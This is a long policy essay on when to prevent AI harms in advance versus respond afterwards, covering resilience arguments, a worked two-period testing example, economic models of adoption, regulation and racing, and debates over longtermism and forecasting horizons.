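Insurance could in theory make liability more effective, because an insurer that can observe a developer's precautions will charge careless developers more. But Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

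### The case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies try to prevent too much. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, is usually a better strategy than anticipation, which means preventing harm beforehand. He stressed that people can end up better off if they learn from their errors. He opened the book by contrasting "trial and error" with "trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work). Under the second, nobody may try something new until somebody has shown it is safe. He associated anticipation with control by a central authority, which has to guess correctly what will go wrong.

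Prevention can also cause deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against regulation, and its sympathetic account, *Risks in the Modern World*, summarises Wildavsky's argument that wealth protects people because richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. An expensive rule makes people poorer, so he wanted every rule to prevent more deaths than it causes. He also complained about exhaustive testing, which delays the release of improved drugs. A Cato Institute review suggests that he paid too little attention to these drugs and so missed some of the best evidence for his complaint.

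Wildavsky also drew on biology, describing how the human body overcomes infection and how ecosystems recover from disruption. The analogy is weaker than it looks because immune systems evolved while enormous numbers of individuals died of infections, and the species survived through those who lived. A harm to all of humanity would leave no unaffected people through whom the species could continue.

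Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a slight error could cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". Bostrom would agree, and he and Wildavsky differ mostly over how many dangers are of this kind.

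The history of the car partly supports both sides. Cox's speed limiter would have been a costly precaution that did nothing about the pollution cars later caused, as Wildavsky would have expected. But the long delay over leaded petrol shows that people can learn from an error only if somebody acts on the evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

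Much of their argument depends on the time between an invention and its effects. The legal review site Jotwell illustrates this with three stages. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Adoption requires firms to change how they work and regulators to be satisfied. In slides on the essay, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If so, institutions will have time to notice and correct many problems.

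The essay gives the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, with safety regulation filling the gaps. They also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty. In a later explanation, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say many effects of AI are unforeseeable and policymakers should learn to react nimbly instead of relying on the "false comfort of prediction".

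Some readers accepted the economic argument but not its conclusions about safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are separate arguments. They expect gradual effects on jobs because diffusion is slow, but they rely on resilience to deal with deliberate misuse. They argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures.

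They are right to keep the arguments apart, because slow adoption offers little protection from misuse. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model against that hospital as soon as it is available. Resilience also takes preparation, because the hospital has to back up its records and repair its software before the attack. Somebody must therefore foresee at least roughly what could go wrong. This forecast can be much less exact than one that justifies blocking a particular model, since backups also help against fires and ordinary criminals. Gans suggests that a library could put tamper-proof dates on historical records now, so that nobody can later pass off an AI-made forgery as an old document.

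*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, points out a limit in the essay's account of work, in which people increasingly spend their time controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say this account does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, the usual conception of which they find incoherent. Their advice is therefore least secure for the systems to which Bostrom's argument applies most strongly. Someone who expects such systems soon can accept nearly everything they say about law firms and still favor preventing harm beforehand.

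### A two-period example

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, gives the standard rule for irreversible investments with uncertain returns. A firm should generally require more than a positive expected profit before it commits, because it may learn by waiting that the investment is a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a society deciding whether to release an advanced AI system.

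Suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 2% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 400 in each period of use. The units could be billions of dollars, and both periods count equally. One period of use reveals whether the system is harmful, and so does one period of testing. Testing costs nothing except the delay. The values of the options, on average, are:

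| | Release can be reversed | Release is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 11.8 | 4 |
| Test for one period, then decide | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Wait for one period and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |

If people release the system now and can withdraw it later, nobody knows in the first period whether it is safe. The expected damage in that period is 2% of 400, or 8, so the period is worth 10 − 8 = 2. In the second period, they keep the system if it is safe, which has a probability of 98% and brings 10, and otherwise withdraw it and get nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and the total is 11.8.

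If people test first, they give up the first period and release the system in the second only if it passed, so the value is again 98% of 10, or 9.8. Whether they could reverse the release doesn't matter, because they already know the test result. If they release now and can't reverse it, the system runs in both periods whatever they discover, and the value is twice 2, or 4. If they wait without learning anything, they lose a period and face the same gamble in the next one, which is worth 2.

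In general, let *b* be the benefit per period, *p* the chance that the system is harmful, and *d* the damage per period if it is. The three main values are:

- releasing now, if the release is reversible: (*b* − *pd*) + (1 − *p*)*b*
- testing first: (1 − *p*)*b*
- releasing now, if the release is permanent: 2(*b* − *pd*)

A reversible release is better than testing first whenever *b* is greater than *pd*, that is, when the benefit of one period exceeds its expected damage. Testing first is better than a permanent release whenever 2*pd* is greater than (1 + *p*)*b*. With these figures, 16 is greater than 10.2, so testing is better, as it would be for any chance of harm above about 1.3%. Yet the expected benefit of a permanent release exceeds its expected damage until the chance of harm reaches 2.5%. Between those two figures, a permanent release would do more good than harm on average but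 would still be a mistake, because testing first would do better. This result follows from simple averages and does not depend on the precautionary principle, the family of rules holding that lack of certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm.

The table also shows how much reversibility is worth. If a release would be permanent, the best choice is to test first, which is worth 9.8. If people can withdraw the system, the best choice is to release it now, which is worth 11.8, so the ability to withdraw it is worth up to 2. If no test exists, the best choice under a permanent release is worth only 4, so that ability is worth up to 7.8. This partly answers Croy's question about how much to spend on keeping mistakes correctable, though it still requires a rough estimate of *p* and *d*.

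Real tests sometimes miss harmful systems. If a test never fails a safe system, testing first is worth 2 plus 7.8 times the chance that the test catches a harmful one. This is better than a permanent release when that chance exceeds about 26%, so even a fairly poor test can be worth a period's delay if nobody can reverse the release. Delaying for a test that reveals nothing is worse than releasing immediately, so it is reasonable to object to a pause during which nobody does any research.

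An average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Under a reversible release, society gains 20 if the system is safe and loses 390 if it isn't. Testing first brings a gain of either 10 or nothing. A government might reasonably give up 2 on average to avoid a small chance of losing 390. If the damage in the first period were human extinction, there would be no second period in which to withdraw the system, so the left-hand column wouldn't apply even if the system had an off switch.

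### How people learn about harm

Published economic models lead to different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about learning and reversal. Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that one will never come.

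In this model the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and speeding up as confidence grows. A sector should switch when its extra output today outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster is about to happen, the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and how much it would then lose. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as doing so would raise its output.

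In another example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur and, if it does, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology then can't switch back, and that the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the 20% chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

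In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume damage rises in proportion to what the technology can do, so a more capable technology is also more dangerous to be stuck with. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result could reverse for a technology whose dangers do not grow with its abilities. The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about probabilities and damage, so they are not a timetable for AI.

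Gans also objects to the assumption that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. He calls this lab learning, since it means that researchers can discover harms without anyone using the technology. In his own model, which has two periods, people learn by use. If the technology is harmful, the chance that they find out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it.

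If adoption is reversible, learning by use favours releasing a system sooner, and even pessimists may want to release it. With the benefit and damage from the two-period example, the expected damage in the first period exceeds the expected benefit once the chance of harm is above 2.5%. But if only use can reveal the harm, releasing is still better than never releasing until the chance of harm reaches about 4.9%, because what people learn in the first period outweighs the expected net loss. Above 2.5%, a conclusive test would be better still, but Gans is considering cases in which no such test exists.

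If adoption is permanent, the best choice depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who would otherwise have released the system everywhere should release it somewhat less widely, to limit the adoption they can't undo. Someone who would otherwise have rejected it may want a small release in order to learn. With a 2% chance of harm, Gans's payoff formula is highest when about 63% of possible users have the system in the first period. The payoff is then about 5.1, compared with 4 for a full release and 9.8 for the conclusive test, so learning by use is a poor substitute for a good test when nobody can reverse the release.

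Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they assumed learning depends only on time, mostly for simplicity, and that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. A laboratory test can show whether a model writes working attack software, but it takes years of use to find out whether pupils who rely on AI stop learning to write. Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but not those that emerge as people change their behaviour in response to the technology and to each other.

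Even when research can reduce a danger, developers have to decide when to do it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can add an extra period of safety research at an earlier or later stage. Waiting has two possible advantages: stronger AI may make the research more productive, and early findings may be out of date by the time the most dangerous model arrives. But the developer lacks the research's protection in the meantime, and pausing with a stronger model can itself be dangerous. If research productivity is constant and the findings remain useful, it is best to do the research early. Waiting can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have become outdated.

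### Who decides when to test

Even if everyone understands the two-period example, a developer may choose badly because it receives much of the benefit and bears only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt a risky technology too early, and that sometimes the wrong businesses adopt it first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform may adopt AI before less harmful businesses do.

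Guerreiro and colleagues examine why taxing each company for the harm it causes might fail. In their model, one developer can release a system to everyone or first try it on a limited group, which they call beta testing. A larger group is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes more people to it. After the trial, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that regulators can't observe what a developer believes.

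If everyone had the same beliefs, charging the developer for actual damage would lead it to test and release as society would want. But an optimistic developer expects to pay very little, so the charge has too little effect on its decisions. The regulator could instead tax expected damage in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

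Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule solves this problem. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows an immediate release. Otherwise, it limits the number of users during a trial, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may expand the release or must withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly. The rule also works when the developer can't pay for all the damage. In that case, charging the developer for actual damage fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. They cite the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a release meant to reveal risks.

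Their case for regulation depends mainly on hidden disagreement about the risk and on limits to what developers can pay. They expect liability to work well where developers know much more than officials, broadly agree with them about the danger, and can pay for the damage. They also model the regulator as competent and independent, though they name capture by large companies as a significant risk.

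Reversibility matters even more. A trial can inform the later decision only if the developer can still withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight, and the best rule is then to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. The two-period example gives a different result, that testing is most valuable when release is permanent, because it includes a later period in which a system that has passed a test can be released. Testing before a permanent release is therefore still very useful if testers can examine the system without releasing it to anyone and can postpone the decision.

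Competition gives developers another reason not to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build AI that can match people at every mental task. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both equally, whichever caused it. Each rival therefore faces the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or lets the other do so, and increasing that harm doesn't slow either of them down. Tan finds that the race can continue even when deploying has a negative expected value.

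The result depends heavily on the assumption that a rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who consider the stage before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The result also depends on the danger being the same whoever wins. A developer that could make its own system much safer by waiting would have something to gain from caution, provided it could still win. Tan suggests making the company that deploys an unsafe system bear a large private loss, and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less disastrous.

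### Sorting particular harms

For each harm, the assessor needs to know whether people could withdraw the system in time, how they would find out about the damage, and whether the company could pay for it. The answers differ greatly, even among harms from the same model.

Responding afterwards can address most of the harm from a biased hiring tool. The company can withdraw the tool, and auditors can measure the bias from its decisions. Most companies could afford to compensate the applicants. But rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved, so few will sue. Regular audits would help more than a long delay before release, though a simple test beforehand costs so little that companies have no good reason to skip it.

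A cyberattack on many hospitals is the kind of harm that should be prevented beforehand. The developer could cut off an attacker's access, but perhaps only after the damage was done, and the cost might exceed the company's total assets. Testers can learn a fair amount about a model's hacking ability without releasing it. If the company plans to publish the weights, the right-hand column of the table applies and the case for testing is stronger. Hospitals need backups in either case, because another developer may release a similar model with less care.

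Neither prevention beforehand nor response afterwards works well against the gradual concentration of power in a few AI companies. Laboratory tests cannot detect it, and by the time it is obvious, customers may be unable to leave. It makes most sense to spend money on keeping the choice of supplier reversible. Governments can insist on contracts that let them take their data to another supplier. They can also pay to keep a second supplier in business, though they may never need it and will face pressure every year to cut the spending. Gans makes a related case for funding several designs of AI, including ones that are losing in the market. He cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safer and more efficient designs.

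## Deciding how far ahead to look

Keeping a second AI supplier in business costs a government money every year, but most of the benefit may come decades later. Officials who consider only the next five years will probably cut the spending. The choice of time span can therefore settle a decision before anyone has made a forecast. Opponents of looking far ahead argue that the distant future is too uncertain to guide action. Their case is good against some kinds of long-range reasoning but much weaker against others.

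### Why anyone looks centuries ahead

Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version. They argue that in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money, the best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They suggest the far future starts about a hundred years from now.

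Their argument begins with the number of people who may yet live. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. Their most cautious estimate is a hundred trillion future people. It assumes ten billion people per century for a million years and leaves out space settlement and conscious machines. If each of these people counts as much as someone alive today, a tiny improvement in their prospects is worth a great deal.

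Most actions make no foreseeable difference to people that far in the future. Correcting a hiring tool this year will probably matter little in two centuries, because employers will have replaced their software many times. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some actions affect which "persistent state" the world enters, meaning a condition that tends to last a very long time once it begins. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a dictatorship that uses AI police and soldiers to crush all opposition, and whose leader hands power to an AI successor that never ages. If the world could enter such a state this century, and people can change the odds now, the effects of their actions would not fade.

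To show how much this could matter, they compare spending on mosquito nets with spending to prevent AI catastrophes. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. If a hundred trillion future people are at stake, $100 saves 100 lives on average, 4,000 times as many as the nets.

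Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard evidence supports either percentage. If both were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, and the nets would be better. They consider such low figures unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

The result also depends on giving future people equal weight. If each year's welfare counted 1% less than the previous year's, a life saved in 500 years would count less than 1/150 as much as a life saved today. According to Greaves and MacAskill, nearly all moral philosophers and many economists reject this kind of discounting. The argument doesn't require believing that it is bad for possible people never to be born. Under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, billions of people might exist anyway, and the argument would concern how well they lived.

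### Cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no reasonable estimate of an action's total long-run effects. As early as 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that people can only pretend to calculate the effects of their actions beyond an "immediate" future.

James Lenman (2000) made a similar argument against the idea that people should choose whatever does the most good overall. A shopper who crosses the road may delay a driver by a minute, and the driver may then conceive a different child than they otherwise would have. That child's descendants may include a tyrant or a great doctor. The shopper's effect on the distant future may therefore be far larger than the effect of anything that happens at the shop, and nobody can know whether it is good or bad.

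Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that this kind of ignorance does little harm to everyday decisions. The shopper has no more reason to think that crossing the road will lead to a tyrant than that staying put will, so the unknown effects plausibly cancel out when she compares the two. She can decide based on the effects she can foresee.

Other effects do not cancel as neatly. Suppose a careful AI company considers delaying its next model for a year. The delay might prevent an accident, or it might let a careless rival take the lead and set the industry's habits for decades. The company has specific reasons for and against delaying, and it can't assume they balance merely because they are hard to weigh. If it can't tell which are stronger, it may not know whether the delay would do more good than harm.

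Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overly pessimistic to suppose that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is convincing for some work, such as research on detecting when a model deceives its users, but less so for a delay by one company in a race. They list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider how a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have acted. Such a person might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of the benefits of bringing about modern science sooner. They reply that people can only act on the possibilities they know of, and that doing so is still rational. That may be true, but a person who expects to look as mistaken as the medieval longtermist has good reason to avoid drastic measures. Greaves and MacAskill suggest two more modest options, funding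 research into what would help and saving money for a time when people know more.

### How long a benefit lasts

Even when people can tell a good effect from a bad one, the good effect may not last. Tarsney examines this problem with a mathematical model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 a year, and each year there is a chance *r* that something ends the benefit permanently. The expected benefit is 1 in the first year, 1 − *r* in the second, (1 − *r*)² in the third, and so on, which adds up to 1/*r*. So the chance of losing the benefit works much like a discount on the future, even for someone who cares about all generations equally.

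| Yearly chance of loss | Total value | Share in first 30 years | Share in first 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% | 10% |

If the yearly chance of loss is 10%, looking 30 years ahead captures nearly all the expected value. If the chance is 0.1%, even looking 100 years ahead misses about nine-tenths of it.

A benefit can end because somebody undoes it, as when a new parliament repeals a law on AI testing. It can also end because the same thing would have happened by then anyway, as when another government would have passed the same law five years later. Tarsney suspects that both are more likely for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, which nobody can reverse or make up for later.

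People rarely know *r*. If it is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the expected total value is the average of the two totals, 10 and 1,000, which is 505. Averaging the rates first gives about 5%, and so a total of only about 20, which is too low. Uncertainty about how long a benefit will last is therefore a reason to look further ahead, which counts against the view that uncertainty alone justifies ignoring distant effects.

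The same calculation is awkward for people who think extinction is likely. Suppose each year of civilisation is worth 1 and civilisation has a 1% chance of ending each year. Its whole future is then worth 100. Removing the risk for one year adds a 1% chance of saving that future, which is a gain of 1. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000, and removing a year's risk again gains 1. However large the yearly risk, a year of complete safety is worth only one extra year of civilisation, because the risks in later years remain.

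The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the "time of perils". Suppose the risk stays at 1% a year for a century and then drops to one in 100,000 a year. Removing the first year's risk would then be worth about 370 years of civilisation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued against this hypothesis in 2022, in work that Tarsney cites. If Thorstad is right, much of the reason for putting the prevention of extinction ahead of everything else disappears.

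Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Tarsney doubts that it would offer much protection from hostile AI or engineered diseases. People a century ago had not imagined most of today's worst dangers, so new ones may replace those that humanity overcomes. He calls the hypothesis plausible but highly speculative. A defender can answer that even if there is only a 10% chance that the danger will fall in this way, removing the first year's risk is still worth about 38 years on average. But nearly all of that value then comes from a possibility that is probably false.

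Tarsney's full model raises the same concern. He compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He deliberately makes the second option look difficult by assuming that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by only one percentage point, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

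If humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size, reducing the risk of extinction is better only when the yearly chance of losing the benefit is below about one in 80 million. If humanity spreads to other stars, the threshold is about one in 7,400. Both thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation on Earth were worth a hundred times today's, the threshold for staying on Earth would rise to 0.6%.

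Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by assigning a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to a very stable civilisation. On these figures, reducing the risk of extinction is worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes, and almost all of the advantage comes from the one-in-a-million possibility that both happen. He concludes that the case for longtermism is sound if people are willing to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits, but that it may otherwise depend on optimistic beliefs about the future.

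Philosophers call this willingness "fanaticism". Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but many would refuse it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety isn't taking a gamble like this. They estimate that its chance of averting catastrophe is at least one in 100,000, and people already take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, for example by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride.

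Many decisions about advanced AI don't depend on whether longtermism is right. If a company believes its next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is about 80 million. That is enough reason not to release it, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Longtermism matters more when people choose between AI safety and other good causes, or when the harm would build slowly and fall mostly on people not yet born.

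### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Some critics object less to the arithmetic than to the scenarios people put into it. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement of misleading readers by moving from "if" a remarkable technology should arrive to "then" we must urgently deal with its consequences. This move treats a doubtful technology as something everyone must prepare for.

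One of his examples comes from the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had sped up from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute about four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that selecting letters by concentrating is not an early form of transmitting thoughts, so the trend might not lead there.

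He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on implausible futures while present technologies go unexamined. He contrasted this with global warming, where governments and the public first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He wanted people to ask why they should now accept a particular promise about the future, rather than ask what the future will bring.

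Nordmann criticized Bostrom, among others, for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann saw this as treating a mere lack of disproof as a reason for concern. Nineteen years later, given what AI systems can already do, Bostrom's warning looks much more reasonable than Nordmann allowed, and Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility. But one good guess doesn't make the general method reliable, and Nordmann's request for evidence that such possibilities are plausible is still fair.

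Defenders of speculation replied that a ban on it would leave scientists without ethical guidance while they were making their most important choices. They thought that attention should go wherever the most value is at stake, and that a severe harm can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. This is a good answer to the complaint about scarce attention, but it sets no limit on how unlikely a harm can be, so it leads back to fanaticism if the imagined disaster is large enough.

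*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* distinguishes testing moral principles from applied ethics, which aims to guide real decisions. A philosopher testing a principle may have some reason to invent an impossible case, but in applied ethics unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify and can divert attention from urgent problems. Someone deciding on an AI release is doing applied ethics, and so needs a way to tell which scenarios are realistic enough to consider.

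### The technological horizon

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. Its defenders recommend it most strongly when four conditions hold:

1. **The technology is improving quickly.** Rules based on last year's products may not fit next year's.
2. **A discovery can reach the whole of society soon after researchers make it.** There may be little time to respond to harm.
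3. **The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.** A mistake could be costly, and so could a missed opportunity.
4. **People can influence the outcome beforehand.** Otherwise foresight would do no good.

AI plainly meets the first and third conditions. The second is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but a company can often deliver a new model to millions of customers in an ordinary software update.

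AI differs most from nanotechnology and cloning on the fourth condition. An ethicist could advise a government on whether to permit human cloning but had little influence over how cloning would work. AI developers decide how an agent behaves, including which requests it refuses and whom it obeys, so they can turn a concern about a future agent into a design requirement.

Defenders of looking far ahead cite the early warnings about biased decision-making software as a success. Researchers showed early on that such software would discriminate if companies used it carelessly, and the harm so far has been smaller than their warnings might have led people to expect. It is plausible that the warnings reduced the harm, but this is hard to prove, because the harm would also be smaller than expected if the researchers had exaggerated the risk.

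To avoid Nordmann's "if and then", anticipation should stay within what its defenders call the "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and society. The imagined system must be a plausible extension of today's systems, and the world it enters must have broadly the same laws, companies and customs as today. If both change freely, almost anything could happen and nobody can say what to do about it.

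Within the horizon, the task is to find hazards and opportunities, not to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that shop, book travel and answer messages for people may remain unreliable for years, become as good as a competent assistant, or far exceed one. We can notice a hazard without knowing which will happen. A few large platforms already control much of online commerce, and an agent owned by one of them could steer its users towards that platform's partners. This makes a further concentration of power more likely, though not inevitable. A possible remedy is to let people use agents that the platforms do not own.

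This method addresses much of Nordmann's complaint because it keeps the "if" explicit. It also weakens the charge that anyone who discusses powerful AI is advertising it, since a statement like "If agents become reliable, this arrangement will be dangerous" doesn't promote the technology.

The hardest question is whether the horizon should include transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society. Its abilities are hard to picture in detail, and so is what it might discover. Even so, the case for including it is fairly strong. If transformative AI arrives within about ten years, today's leading companies will probably build it with methods related to today's, and most of today's institutions will still exist. People today would therefore already know something about the system and the world around it, and could influence its developers now.

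The case depends on both similarities, and each is open to doubt. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, shares much of its design with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Yet few people who studied GPT-2 could have listed R1's abilities, so a related design gives only limited information about what a system will be able to do. The second similarity may hold on the day transformative AI arrives but not for long afterwards, since such a system would by definition change the society around it. The horizon therefore probably includes the arrival of transformative AI and the decisions leading up to it, but not life twenty years later.

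People can still do useful work at this distance. The most cautious approach is to ask what a company's stated aim leaves out. If a company says it will build a safe superintelligence, people can ask how voters would keep control of it. The system might obey every instruction from its owners and still take important decisions away from the public.

A bolder approach is to look for assumptions that existing institutions rely on and that advanced AI would make false. A public consultation, for example, assumes that each reply comes from a person with limited time, which would no longer hold if software could copy itself a million times. Officials can notice this without knowing the software's goals. The most ambitious approach is to develop a full political theory for a world with transformative AI. Such a theory has the weakest evidence behind it, though it is more credible if it explains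 step by step how today's society would become that world.

### The charge of false precision

Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, accept that future people matter. But they make three main criticisms of the methods longtermists use.

One criticism of looking far ahead is that it encourages technological determinism. If people assume that superintelligence is coming, they discuss how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This is a reasonable criticism of executives who describe their own plans as inevitable, but it does not apply to a forecast of what would happen if a system were built, which can lead to the conclusion that a company should not build it.

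The criticism of false precision is more damaging. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction come from asking experts about something that has never happened, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads can be measured over many tosses. Multiplying such a guess by trillions of future lives produces an exact-looking number that can outweigh every other consideration. Loi and colleagues suspect that this favours dangers with short, simple causes. They describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity is then unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, although it gets far less attention from longtermists.

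Their comparison is itself a judgement about the probability of unprecedented events, and they acknowledge that the bias they suspect needs more research. Anyone who cares about the future has to make such judgements, but Greaves and MacAskill's figures are still open to the criticism, because it is easy to change a guess a hundredfold and hard to show that the change is wrong. It is safer to use such numbers to find out which assumptions a decision depends on than to rank every cause in the world.

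Loi and colleagues also argue that the calculations only look neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, but adding up welfare leaves little room for rights, which many people think nobody may violate to increase the total. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and no serious moral prohibition applies, people should choose an option that is close to the best. They do not claim that a better future would justify atrocities, but Loi and colleagues reply that this view still treats people as containers of value. The disagreement matters most when protecting the future would require harming someone now, which testing a model before release seldom requires.

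They propose instead working on present harms in ways that leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives". That is also a claim about long-term effects. This work may be among the better ways to help future people if courts and regulators that learn to hold AI companies to account today are still doing so in fifty years. But if the next government can easily dismantle these institutions, Tarsney's doubts about institutional reform apply. Comparing the two approaches therefore requires asking how long such institutions usually last, which historians can study.

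### A rule for choosing a time span

How far ahead to forecast events is a separate question from how long an effect may last once it begins. A company that publishes a model's weights next month needs to forecast only what people could do with the model, even though the change is permanent. The forecast should extend to the point where the harm would become hard to undo. Beyond that point, people can estimate how long the harm would last without predicting particular events.

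This gives a procedure that an official or a company can follow for each harm:

1. **Find the point of no return.** Estimate when the release, contract or dependence would become too costly to reverse, and forecast up to then.
2. **Check that the forecast is within the horizon.** Name the feature of a plausible future system that would cause the harm, and the existing institution or group that it would affect. If nobody can name them, put the harm on a list for later review.
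3. **Estimate how long the effect would last.** Try yearly chances of loss of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and include the chance that the same benefit would have come anyway.
4. **See whether the decision changes.** If the action is worthwhile at all three rates, there is no need to argue about the distant future. If it is worthwhile only at the lowest, ask for specific evidence that the effect would last, and meanwhile prefer steps that are cheap or that also help people soon.

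Suppose a government can pay 30 once to make its records easy to move between AI suppliers, for a benefit of 1 a year. If the benefit has a 10% chance of ending each year, it is worth 10 in total, less than the project costs. If the chance is 1%, it is worth 100. The project breaks even at about 3.3%, when the benefit lasts 30 years on average. To judge whether it would last that long, officials can look at how long earlier standards for public records survived, which is much easier than predicting the future of AI.

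The cut-off can also change the decision. At a 1% chance of loss, the first 30 years are worth only 26, so a government that ignores everything later would reject the project, while one that counts 36 years or more would accept it.

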